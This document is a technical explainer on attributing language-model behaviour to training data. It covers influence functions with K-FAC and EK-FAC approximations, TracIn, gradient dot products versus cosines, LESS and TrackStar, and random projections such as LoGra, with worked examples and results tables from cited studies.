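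TrackStar's matrix is a compressed empirical Fisher matrix with a further adjustment. Sindlinger and colleagues describe it as combining a matrix computed from the training examples with one computed from the queries. The method sets the mixture so that the 1,000 directions most typical of the queries count for less. If all the queries share a sentence pattern, for instance, a candidate gets less credit for merely matching it. The adjustment may improve a search, but it moves the matrix further from the Hessian in the original formula.

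### K-FAC and EK-FAC for one layer

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) uses the structure of the network to avoid building a large matrix. Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply a list of inputs x by a matrix of weights W. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs has 64 million weights. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so it can treat this layer separately, but the layer's curvature matrix would still have 4 quadrillion entries. K-FAC approximates this matrix in four steps.

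1. Record the inputs and the errors. The program runs the model on training text and saves the layer's inputs x, also called activations. It samples the next token from the model and works backwards from the loss to find the errors e, which are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. For a single token, the gradient for the weight from input j to output i is eᵢxⱼ. All 64 million gradient entries therefore follow from just 20,000 numbers.
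2. Average them separately. Each entry of the curvature matrix is an average of the form eᵢxⱼeₖxₗ. K-FAC assumes that the inputs and errors are independent, which splits this into the average of xⱼxₗ times the average of eᵢeₖ. The averages for the inputs form a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix A, and those for the errors form a 16,000 × 16,000 matrix S. Together they have 272 million entries.
3. Invert the two small matrices. The layer's approximate curvature matrix is the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, which contains every product of an entry of A and an entry of S. Its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so the program never has to build the large matrix.
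4. Correct the query's gradient. If Q is the query's gradient for this layer, arranged in the same shape as W, the corrected gradient is S⁻¹QA⁻¹. Its dot product with the candidate's gradient is the layer's contribution to the influence score, and the program adds up the contributions of all the layers.

The independence assumption can be quite wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight and two equally common cases: an input of 1 with an error of 3, and an input of 3 with an error of 1. The gradient is 3 in both cases, so the average squared gradient is 9. K-FAC estimates it as 25 by multiplying the average squared input by the average squared error, which are both 5.

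Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) fixes this kind of error. In the larger example, the eigenvectors of A and S define 64 million perpendicular directions for the layer. K-FAC takes the curvature in each direction to be an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC keeps the directions but makes another pass through training text to measure the average squared gradient in each one, and uses it as the curvature. To correct a query's gradient, the program expresses it in these directions, divides each entry by the measured curvature plus λ, and converts the result back to the original coordinates. In the example with one weight, EK-FAC gives the correct value of 9.

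The correction also helps with long passages, whose gradients are sums over many tokens. The average squared gradient of a T-token passage is T times that of one token if the token gradients are independent and average zero, but T² times if they are all identical. Grosse and colleagues computed A and S as if the tokens were independent, then measured the eigenvalues on whole passages. This gives the right curvature along each of EK-FAC's directions, but the directions can still be wrong.

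### Reaching 52 billion parameters

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues were the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions. They studied models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They considered only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters. They treated the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, as fixed.

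EK-FAC must store the eigenvectors of A and S as well as the corrected eigenvalues. For the 4,000 × 16,000 layer above, that is 336 million numbers, more than five times as many as the layer has weights. To save memory on the largest model, the researchers split A and S into two blocks each and ignored interactions between the blocks. Splitting the matrices changed the scores only slightly on the 810-million-parameter model.

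EK-FAC made it quick to correct the query's gradient, so most of the remaining time went into computing the candidates' gradients. Doing this for the whole pretraining corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining itself, and a simple implementation would repeat the work for every query. The researchers tried two ways to reduce this work. The first was to use TF-IDF, a standard search method, to select the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, and to score only those. This can miss passages that affect the behaviour but share few words with the query.

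The other approach, query batching, processed dozens of queries in a single pass through the training text. To fit the queries in memory, the researchers approximated each layer's corrected query gradient with a rank-32 matrix, which hardly changed the scores. This reduces the 64 million numbers in the example to about 640,000. The researchers used query batching to search at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens.

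*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* compares the scores with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model, rather than with the results of retraining. The tests covered several small networks and five queries to the 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both correlated better than the gradient dot product in every case. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several queries. On the language model, EK-FAC's top-ranked passages clearly shared words with the query, while the dot product's had no noticeable connection to it.

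These results support EK-FAC as a fast way to calculate the damped formula. However, Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that G cannot represent learning that requires several layers to change together nonlinearly. They also did not run a PBRF comparison on the 52-billion-parameter model, which produced many of their most striking examples.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) later extended EK-FAC to attention layers, treating two of their weight matrices together because they interact strongly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still applies EK-FAC to MLP layers, using the software package Kronfluence. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using only four Nvidia H200 chips. But each run scored just 512 passages to test speed, and searching a pretraining corpus would take far longer.

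### Does a better approximation give better scores?

A more accurate inverse Hessian doesn't necessarily produce more useful scores, because the influence formula is itself an approximation. Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 small images of handwritten digits and measured the LDS with 100 random subsets and 50 training runs per subset, or 5,000 runs for each setting. To measure an approximation's error, they multiplied a gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian, and measured how far the result was from the original gradient.

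More accurate approximations consistently had a higher LDS. The exact Hessian ranked first, with G level or close behind, followed by G without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The table shows how much each simplification from the exact Hessian to K-FAC contributed to the total error and to the total loss of LDS. The network had eight layers of 16 units, and the columns give results after 10, 100 and 1,000 passes over the training data.

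| Simplification | Share of error: 10 / 100 / 1,000 passes | Share of LDS loss: 10 / 100 / 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the Hessian with G | 4% / 3% / 0% | 72% / 19% / 5% |
| Ignore interactions between layers | 7% / 13% / 8% | 13% / 26% / 47% |
| Use EK-FAC within each layer | 30% / 27% / 51% | −2% / 30% / 9% |
| Replace EK-FAC's eigenvalues with K-FAC's | 60% / 58% / 41% | 18% / 24% / 39% |

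Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues cause most of the error. This is true after 10 and 100 passes, but after 1,000 passes the step from separate layers to EK-FAC causes more error than the eigenvalues do. An approximation that adds little error can also cause most of the loss in LDS. After 10 passes, replacing the Hessian with G caused only 4% of the error but 72% of the LDS loss.

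The differences between the methods shrank as training approached convergence and grew with the depth of the network. Language models are deep and usually not trained to convergence, so the choice of approximation could matter a great deal for them. But the networks tested had only a few thousand parameters and no attention layers, and Hong and colleagues warn that the ranking of the methods may not carry over to larger models. They also discarded eigenvalues smaller than 10⁻⁴ instead of using damping, so the results may differ under the damping that most practitioners use.

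Wang and colleagues found further evidence that accuracy matters. Their method, ASTRA, starts with EK-FAC's estimate and improves it with an iterative solver. The solver uses the EK-FAC matrix to rescale each step so that steep and shallow directions converge at more similar speeds, usually within 200 steps. ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every test, including one on GPT-2 that involved fine-tuning 1,000 models. Its LDS was around 0.5 in many tests, and often 0.6 when the researchers averaged the scores from several trained models. The largest improvement, from 0.25 to 0.6 with averaging, was for an image classifier with convolutional layers. EK-FAC needs extra assumptions for such layers, so the gain for language models may be smaller.

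The evidence from pretrained language models is less clear. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with and without the texts that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and checked whether influence scores could find those texts. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while using no curvature correction did worst. But correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues did not clearly improve the results. This does not contradict Hong and colleagues, because the study applied K-FAC to compressed gradients and tested whether the scores found the right texts, not whether they predicted the results of retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite fine-tuning experiments in which the identity matrix, which makes no curvature correction, often did as well as EK-FAC.

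## Gradient similarity: the dot product and the cosine

Without a curvature correction, the influence score is the gradient dot product, q·a. This is a crude approximation to the full formula, but a useful estimate of how one more training step on the candidate would change the query's loss. Many current methods scale both gradients to length one before taking the dot product, which can completely change the ranking of candidates.

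### What one training step does

The dot product gives only the first-order effect of a step. For plain gradient descent with a learning rate of η, a more accurate estimate of the change in the query's loss is

−η·(q·a) + ½·η²·(aᵀH_q a)

where H_q is the Hessian of the query's own loss. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate and the square of the length of a, so the dot product is a good guide only when the step is small.

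Steps in ordinary training are often small enough for the first term to approximate the change in loss well. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters and tracked its loss on 100 test images. They found a correlation of 0.978 between the actual change in loss at each step and the change predicted by the first term. Each step used a batch of examples, so the prediction was the average of the predictions for the individual examples.

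### TracIn adds up the steps

Garima and colleagues used this result to score examples over a whole training run. In the ideal version of their method, TracIn, a program records the query's loss before and after every step that uses the candidate, and adds up the reductions. If each step uses a single example, the scores of all the training examples add up to exactly the total fall in the query's loss. To save computation, TracIn replaces each reduction with its first-order estimate:

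TracIn = Σₜ ηₜ·(qₜ·aₜ)

The sum covers the training steps t that used the candidate, and qₜ and aₜ are the two gradients at step t. With batches of b examples, each term is divided by b. The ideal version assumes single-example batches and plain gradient descent, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic.

Even the estimate requires replaying the whole training run, so the practical version sums η·(q·a) over a few saved checkpoints. It can also score a text the model never trained on, by estimating the effect a training step on that text would have at each checkpoint.

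TracIn credits a training example for the steps that used it, so its score can differ from the example's leave-one-out effect. If a training set contains two copies of a passage, removing one may change almost nothing, because the model still learns from the other. TracIn still gives both copies credit.

The choice of checkpoints matters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that using only a few may reduce accuracy. In the digit classifier, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum better than the final checkpoint did, because the gradients had become small by the end. In a classifier of small photographs with some wrong labels, an early checkpoint mostly revealed mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one mostly revealed mislabelled trucks. Searches of pretraining data often use only the final checkpoint. Chang and colleagues suspect that this weakens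 their results for very common facts, such as Munich being in Germany, because a model learns these facts early and their gradients are small by the end of training.

### Later training can erase a step

TracIn counts the immediate effect of each training step but leaves out how later steps change that effect. In the earlier two-parameter model, with curvatures of 1 and 100 and a learning rate of 0.005, each later step multiplies an earlier movement by 1 − 0.005×1 = 0.995 along the first parameter and by 1 − 0.005×100 = 0.5 along the second. After ten steps, 95% of the movement along the first parameter remains, but only 0.1% along the second.

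This links the dot product to the full influence formula. If the model trains on the candidate at every step, the remaining movements along a direction with curvature h add up to

η·(1 + (1 − ηh) + (1 − ηh)² + …) = 1/h

per unit of gradient, which is the inverse curvature. Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, prove the general version of this result for a model at a minimum, if every step uses all the training examples and the learning rate settles at a small enough constant.

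### Correcting for Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam, which moves each parameter by −η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the parameter's gradients and v is a running average of their squares. To estimate the effect of one Adam step, one can compute this update with the candidate's gradient included and take the dot product of the update and the query's gradient. The result combines the candidate's effect with that of earlier batches, because m also contains their gradients.

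Dividing by √v once is a weaker correction than dividing by the curvature. In the two-parameter model, candidate w, with the gradient (0, 2), scored 2 with the plain dot product and 0.02 with the inverse Hessian. If v matches the curvatures and we ignore the earlier gradients in m, the Adam correction gives 2/10 = 0.2.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much error the wrong optimiser causes. They left one example out of one training step, replayed the rest of the run with the same batches, and recorded the change in loss on a separate validation example. They then compared two formulas, both of which follow the effect of the missing example through every later step. For plain gradient descent, the prediction for an example used at step s of a run that ends at step T is

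ηₛ·q_T·(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1})···(I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1})·aₛ

The other formula traces the effect of removing the same example through the updates of AdamW, a common variant of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and actual effects for the highest and lowest learning rates in each setting. The developers used AdamW in every case.

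| Model and training data | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, instructions | 6×10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
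| | 5×10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula was better in every case, but the largest relative improvement, sixfold for the convolutional network, only raised the correlation from 0.015 to 0.090. Using the right optimiser does not help much when the learning rate is high. In the fully connected network, most of the remaining error came from the straight-line estimate of how the parameters would change. This error grows with the learning rate and accumulates over the steps that follow. For examples used just before the end of training, the ranking within each batch was nearly perfect at all three learning rates tested.

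One remedy is therefore to predict only a few steps ahead. Deng and colleagues selected training examples during a run by their estimated effect K steps later. In a digit classifier, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. In all four settings they tried, selecting examples by their effect a small or moderate number of steps ahead did at least as well as scoring them over a completed run and then retraining. They also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. In the digit classifiers, the rank correlation between the estimated and true errors was between 0.83 and 0.89. None of the tests used a model with more than about a billion parameters.

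These results support using the dot product to predict the effect of the next training step, but they give much less support for using it, or even the more elaborate formulas, to estimate how an example from early in training affected the finished model.

### Why long gradients rank first

A candidate can have a high dot product with the query either because its gradient points in a similar direction to the query's gradient or because its gradient is long. Several kinds of text have long gradients for reasons unrelated to the query.

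A badly fitted example has a long gradient because the model's error on it is large. The dot product of that gradient with itself is the square of its length, which Garima and colleagues used to find mislabelled examples. They gave wrong labels to 10% of a set of photographs and ranked every photograph by its TracIn score on itself. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled photographs.

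Unusual examples have the same problem, and correcting for curvature does not remove it. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) used influence functions with an approximate inverse Hessian to find the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places on these lists. The model gave these images' labels an average probability of 0.511, so many of them were outliers or mislabelled.

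If the program computes a text's loss by adding up the losses of its tokens, a longer text usually has a longer gradient. Chang and colleagues do this, and without scaling, their search often returned long, irrelevant passages. If the program averages the losses instead, much of the variation between tokens cancels out in long texts, so short texts have the longest gradients and the dot product tends to give them higher scores.

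### How the cosine reverses a ranking

Suppose a query has the gradient (1, 0), candidate c has (10, 10), and candidate d has (3, 0.3). The table compares the two candidates' scores. It also compares the estimated effect of training on each candidate, first for one step with a learning rate of 0.01 and then for a step that moves the parameters by a fixed distance of 0.03.

| Candidate | Gradient length | Dot product | Cosine | Change in query loss, one step | Change in query loss, fixed distance |
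|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 14.14 | 10 | 0.71 | −0.100 | −0.021 |
| d | 3.01 | 3 | 0.995 | −0.030 | −0.030 |

One step on c lowers the query's loss more than three times as much as one step on d, yet d has the higher cosine. The step on c also moves the second parameter by 0.1, which doesn't affect this query's loss but may change many other behaviours. c would also have the higher dot product for a query with the gradient (0, 1), so a few candidates with large gradients, like c, can rank at the top for every query.

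The last column shows what the cosine measures: the effect on the query for a fixed amount of overall change. Barshan and colleagues call this relative influence. Their method lets each candidate have its own weight ε, but limits the distance that the parameters may move to δ. Since the formula predicts a movement of ε·H⁻¹a, a candidate whose H⁻¹a is long must have a small weight. The largest possible effect on the query's loss is then

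δ·|q·(H⁻¹a)| / ‖H⁻¹a‖

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. If H is the identity, this is the size of the cosine multiplied by δ and the length of q, which are the same for every candidate. The cosine itself keeps its sign, so it can still separate helpful candidates from harmful ones.

Barshan and colleagues also propose a version that limits the change in the model's predictions rather than in its parameters. It divides the influence score by the square root of the example's influence on itself, a·(H⁻¹a). If H is replaced with the identity, this version also ranks candidates by the cosine.

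With relative influence, the lists of the five most helpful images contained about 26,430 different images, and their average probability rose to 0.928. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the researchers removed the top-ranked example for each of 100 test images and retrained the model. Removing the examples chosen by relative influence changed the model's parameters and losses about a tenth as much as removing those chosen by ordinary influence.

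Barshan and colleagues want typical, specific examples that could explain a prediction to a user, and they acknowledge that outliers may be more useful for debugging. Liu and Yang object that the limit on overall change has no theoretical justification, and that the tests do not show that the chosen examples influenced the prediction most. The objection is fair, because a different example for every query is more informative than the same outlier each time, but it did not necessarily influence the prediction more.

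### LESS: choosing data for fine-tuning

Gradient cosines became common in language-model research partly through *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing fine-tuning data. It starts with a few examples of a task and about 270,000 candidate instructions with answers. The method has five steps.

1. Train briefly on a random 5% of the candidates, saving a checkpoint after each of four passes. This uses LoRA, a technique that freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, only 135 million numbers change.
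2. At each checkpoint, compute the task examples' gradients and the Adam update for each candidate, with respect to the LoRA parameters only. A random projection then shortens them.
3. Average the gradients of the task examples within each subtask, such as questions in one language.
4. Take the cosine between each average and each candidate's Adam update, multiply it by the learning rate, and add the results over the checkpoints. A candidate's score is its highest total for any subtask.
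5. Select the top 5% and fine-tune a model on them.

Xia and colleagues compared this with the same procedure using dot products. They tested Llama 2 on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), TydiQA (questions about passages in many languages) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). Higher scores are better.

| Test | Random 5% | Top 5% by dot product | Top 5% by cosine | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
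| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.3 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| TydiQA | 52.7 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 37.4 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

On average, the dot product did slightly worse than random selection. Xia and colleagues average the loss over the tokens of an answer, so the dot product favoured short answers. For BBH, the examples selected by the dot product were less than a fifth as long as random ones, while those selected by the cosine were about as long as random ones. But for MMLU, even the examples selected by the cosine were only a seventh as long as random ones.

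The Adam correction helped less than the scaling. In another comparison, the average over the three tests was 50.5 with the correction and 49.7 with plain gradients, though plain gradients did slightly better on TydiQA. The brief training at the start mattered more. When plain gradients were taken from the original model, without that training, the average was 46.2, hardly above the 46.0 for random selection. Using one checkpoint from the brief training instead of four gave 47.8. A high cosine measured before the brief training may therefore be a poor guide to what fine-tuning will do.

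LESS tests whether a large group of high-scoring examples improves a model, so its success does not show that the individual scores are accurate. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, also cite later work in which comparing a model's internal activations selected better data at larger scales. They still train their own, much faster model to imitate the cosine of LoRA gradients, because estimates of the inverse Hessian can be unstable and the cosine ignores gradient length. They also compared LESS with GradSim, a simpler gradient-similarity method, on a 1-billion-parameter model. LESS was better at finding toxic examples hidden among ordinary conversations. When the task was to find training texts that stated a given fact, LESS retrieved slightly more correct texts in its top 50, but GradSim ranked the first correct text higher and took about a third of the time.

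### TrackStar

TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues used to search the whole of English C4, combines the cosine with two curvature corrections. For each text z, it computes

G(z) = R^(−1/2)·P·(g/√V)

where g is the gradient of the text's loss, V holds the optimiser's average squared gradients, P is the random matrix that shortens the result, and R is the curvature matrix of the shortened gradients. R^(−1/2) is the square root of the inverse of R. The influence score is the cosine between G(query) and G(candidate). Each of the two vectors contains half of the correction, so their dot product contains the whole inverse of R. Scaling them to length one gives the version of relative influence that limits the change in the model's predictions.

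The researchers searched C4 for passages that influenced the answers to 5,415 factual queries. The tail-patch score was +0.04 percentage points for the dot product, +1.95 for the cosine, +2.11 for TrackStar and +0.83 for a keyword search. Both the dot product and the cosine included the correction by V, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from scaling the gradients to length one.

A more detailed test used 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences as candidates. The table shows how each part of TrackStar contributed. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how well a method finds sentences that state the fact. It is 1 if such a sentence always ranks first, and 1/2 if the highest-ranked one is always second.

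| Divides by √V | Uses R | Scales to length one | MRR | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.064 | +0.35 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.266 | +0.65 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.300 | +0.71 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.290 | +0.85 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.295 | +0.87 |
| Yes | Yes, adjusted for the queries | Yes | 0.365 | +0.90 |

Scaling helped more than any other single change. V and R added less when used together than separately, probably because both estimate the curvature. Adjusting R to discount what the queries have in common mainly helped find sentences that state the fact. The first two rows are much closer together than the dot product and cosine were on C4. One likely reason is that Wikipedia sentences vary less in length than C4 passages, which can have up to 2,048 tokens.

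### Why scaling helps on a test that does not reward it

The size of this improvement is surprising. The tail-patch score measures the effect of one training step, with no limit on how much the rest of the model changes, so c should score higher than d in the example. If the dot products were accurate and the steps small, the candidates with the highest dot products should have the highest tail-patch scores.

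Chang and colleagues conclude that scaling removes noise. To see how this could happen, suppose the query's gradient has length 1. A relevant passage has a gradient of length 5 and a cosine of 0.5, so its true dot product is 2.5. An irrelevant passage has a gradient of length 1,000 at right angles to the query's, so its true dot product is 0. If compression adds an error of 0.01 to each cosine, the irrelevant passage's dot product becomes 10 and it ranks first, even though its cosine is only 0.01. Among 365 million candidates, irrelevant passages with errors like this can easily fill the top ten.

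Long gradients also make the first-order estimate less accurate. Suppose the query's loss has a curvature of 1 in both directions and the learning rate is 0.1. The dot product predicts that a step on c will lower the loss by 1, but the second-order term adds 1, so the loss does not change. For d, the predicted fall is 0.3 and the actual fall is 0.255. At this learning rate, only the cosine ranks c and d correctly.

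Liu and Yang found evidence of a related error in logistic regression. They removed 100 training images one at a time, retrained each time, and compared the actual parameter changes with estimates from influence functions and from a method that follows the training run. The errors in the estimates grew roughly in proportion to the length of the gradient. In language models, they also found examples with very long token gradients whose removal barely changed the parameters.

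The optimiser may also contribute. Chang and colleagues took the test step with Adafactor, which limits unusually large updates. A passage whose gradient is ten times as long may therefore not produce a step ten times as long, which would make the test closer to the cosine than to the dot product.

### A few tokens can still dominate

Scaling the gradient of a whole passage does not change the balance between its tokens. Suppose ten tokens each have the gradient (1, 0), the same as the query's, and one badly predicted token has the gradient (0, 100). The passage's gradient is their sum, (10, 100), and its cosine with the query's is 0.10. Scaling each token's gradient to length one before summing gives (10, 1), which raises the cosine to 0.995.

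Liu and Yang tested this change on models that had learned invented biographies. For each personal detail that a model reproduced correctly, they checked whether the top-ranked training text was the biography of the right person. The biographies stated the details directly in one test, while in the other the model had to work them out, for example by giving the date of the festival on which someone was born. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for the largest GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters).

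| Score | Details stated directly | Details worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 5.6% | 12.9% |
| Cosine | 12.2% | 5.7% |
| Relative influence | 21.9% | 17.1% |
| Cosine after scaling each token | 95.6% | 50.0% |

Retraining without each text confirmed that the right person's biography was the most influential text for details stated directly. That biography was the most influential in only about 13% of cases where the model had to work out the detail, so the second column shows how well a method finds the expected text rather than the most influential one.

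The first column is strong evidence that scaling whole passages is not enough for this task. But the biographies were synthetic, and each detail belonged to only one person, so the result may not hold for facts that appear in thousands of web pages. Xia and colleagues also considered scoring tokens separately, but judged that this would take too much computation for large language models.

### What the cosine gives up

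The cosine doesn't measure the size of an effect. A candidate with the gradient (0.003, 0.0003) has the same cosine with the query as d, although a training step on it would have a thousandth of the effect. A passage that the model has almost memorised can therefore rank first even if further training on it would change almost nothing. LESS has the same problem across checkpoints, because for a given learning rate it gives a checkpoint with tiny gradients as much weight as one with large gradients.

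Cosines also cannot be added up over examples. To first order, the effect of a batch is the average of its examples' separate effects, so adding dot products gives an estimate of the effect of a whole collection. The dot products of c and d with the query add up to 13, which is also the query's dot product with their combined gradient, (13, 10.3). Their cosines add up to 1.70, although a cosine cannot exceed 1, and the cosine of the combined gradient is 0.78. Estimating how much a group of documents matters therefore requires combining the gradients before scaling them, or recording their lengths.

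The cosine can exaggerate the importance of very short texts. Suppose every token's gradient has length 1. Each mention of a name contributes a gradient in the query's direction, and all the other tokens contribute gradients at right angles to it and to each other. A ten-token text that mentions the name once has a dot product of 1 and a cosine of 1/√(1 + 9) = 0.32. A thousand-token biography that mentions it five times has a dot product of 5 but a cosine of only 5/√(25 + 995) = 0.16. The short text ranks higher, although a gradient step on the biography would have five times the effect.

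Some of TrackStar's results fit this pattern. For a query about the citizenship of the television cook Rachael Ray, the top-ranked passage in C4 was a copyright notice and the title of a snack feature on her show, written twice. For a query about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the second-ranked passage was a one-line comment praising a song by a different Alemayehu. But TrackStar also returned long, repetitive passages, and Chang and colleagues did not report how a text's length affects its rank.

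## Random projection: compressing gradients to a searchable size

A gradient scaled to length one still has as many entries as the model has parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each gradient takes up 32 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The gradients of all 365 million passages in English C4 would take up about 12 million terabytes. Chang and colleagues compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, about 120,000 times fewer, and their index took up 87 terabytes. Compression adds a random error to every score, and reducing that error takes more storage.

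### How random signs preserve a dot product

A random projection multiplies a gradient with p entries by a matrix P that has p columns but only k rows, where k is the projection dimension. In the simplest version, every entry of P is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so each of the k results is the sum of the gradient's entries with random signs. Dividing the results by √k keeps the gradient's length roughly the same.

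Take the gradients q = (3, 4) and a = (4, 3), whose dot product is 24. The row (1, 1) turns both of them into 7, and the product of the results is 49. The row (1, −1) turns them into −1 and 1, and the product is −1. Both estimates are badly wrong, but their average is exactly 24. This works because the product for a row with signs s₁ and s₂ is

(s₁q₁ + s₂q₂)(s₁a₁ + s₂a₂) = q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + s₁s₂(q₁a₂ + q₂a₁)

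The first two terms add up to the dot product. The last term is 25 or −25 with equal probability, so it averages to zero. A projection with k rows averages k of these estimates, which shrinks the typical error in proportion to 1/√k.

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, extends this to a set of n vectors. For a chosen error ε, a suitable random matrix with a number of rows proportional to log(n)/ε² will, with high probability, keep the distance between every pair of vectors within a factor of 1 ± ε. This also roughly preserves dot products, because q·a = (‖q‖² + ‖a‖² − ‖q − a‖²)/2. Sindlinger and colleagues fill the matrix with random signs, which give the same guarantee as values from a normal distribution.

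The required dimension does not depend on the number of parameters, and it grows slowly with the size of the collection. A corpus a thousand times larger than C4 would need a dimension only about 35% larger. But the error in a dot product scales with the lengths of the two gradients, not with the dot product itself. For gradients of length one, an error of 0.01 hardly matters if the true cosine is 0.5, but it can hide a cosine of 0.005.

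### How much noise a search can tolerate

If two gradients are at right angles, their cosine after projection to k dimensions is a random number with a standard deviation of about 1/√k. A search of C4 takes the highest of 365 million such numbers. For N independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest is usually slightly below √(2 ln N) standard deviations, which is 6.3 for C4. The table applies this estimate to several values of k.

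| Projection dimension | Typical error in a cosine | Highest score by chance in C4 | Size of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 1.5 TB |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.10 | 6 TB |
| 65,536 | 0.004 | 0.025 | 96 TB |
| 1,048,576 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 1,530 TB |

(The 96 terabytes match the 87 that Chang and colleagues report if they count a terabyte as 2⁴⁰ bytes.)

At a dimension of 65,536, a passage with a true cosine of 0.1 easily stands out from the noise, but one with a true cosine of 0.01 does not, because nearly two million unrelated passages would score above 0.01 by chance. Halving the noise takes four times the storage. Repeating the search with the same random matrix would reproduce the same errors, but a second index with a different matrix would show which top results scored high by chance.

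These figures are for an ordinary projection of unrelated gradients. Real gradients also share directions that have nothing to do with the query, and increasing the projection dimension does not remove them.

### Projecting the two halves of a gradient

An ordinary projection is hard to compute for a large model. With 8 billion columns and 65,536 rows, P would have 524 trillion entries and fill about 2 petabytes. A program could generate the entries from a random seed as needed, but it would still have to multiply each gradient by the whole matrix, which takes longer than computing the gradient.

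*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called LoGra that avoids this. Like K-FAC, LoGra works with each linear layer's inputs and errors instead of the full gradient. For the earlier layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs, it could work as follows.

1. As the model processes the passage, multiply each token's inputs by a random 64 × 4,000 matrix, which leaves 64 numbers.
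2. As the program works backwards from the loss, multiply each token's errors by a random 64 × 16,000 matrix, which also leaves 64 numbers.
3. For each token, multiply every shortened error by every shortened input. Add up the resulting 64 × 64 tables over all the tokens to get 4,096 numbers for the layer.

The result is the same as computing the layer's full gradient and multiplying it by a small matrix on each side, but the program never has to build the gradient's 64 million entries. The two small matrices have 1.28 million entries together, while an ordinary projection to 4,096 numbers would need 262 billion. For a whole model with 8 billion parameters, Choe and colleagues put the small matrices at 1 gigabyte and the ordinary projection at 128 terabytes.

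TrackStar uses the same two-sided projection, which Garima and colleagues had already proposed for TracIn. Chang and colleagues divide the model's 32 layers into eight blocks of four and treat the attention and MLP weights in each block separately. They project each of the resulting 16 groups to 64 × 64 numbers, for a total of 65,536.

Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a billion tokens of web text. The compressed gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. At the reported speed of 4,696 tokens per second on one Nvidia A100 chip, computing them takes about 59 hours. LoGra then compared 79,000 query-passage pairs per second, while EK-FAC compared 12 because it has to recompute the passages' gradients for each batch of queries. At these speeds, comparing 256 queries with all the passages would take LoGra less than two hours and EK-FAC 11,300 hours. At the paper's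 price of $4 per hour, EK-FAC would cost about $45,000 and LoGra about $250, including computing the compressed gradients but not storing them.

Much of this 6,500-fold speed-up comes from batching, because LoGra handled 256 queries at a time and EK-FAC only four. When both handled four, LoGra was about 130 times as fast. The query batching that Grosse and colleagues used with EK-FAC would probably narrow the gap somewhat. In retraining tests on two image classifiers and GPT-2, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC but clearly more accurate than the gradient dot product.

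### Sparse projections

Another way to save time is to fill most of P with zeros. In a CountSketch, each column has one nonzero entry, which is +1 or −1. The program goes through the gradient once and either adds each entry to a randomly chosen cell of the output or subtracts it from that cell. With two cells, the gradient (3, −1, 2, 5) could become (3 − 2, −1 + 5) = (1, 4). This takes one addition or subtraction per entry, however many cells there are.

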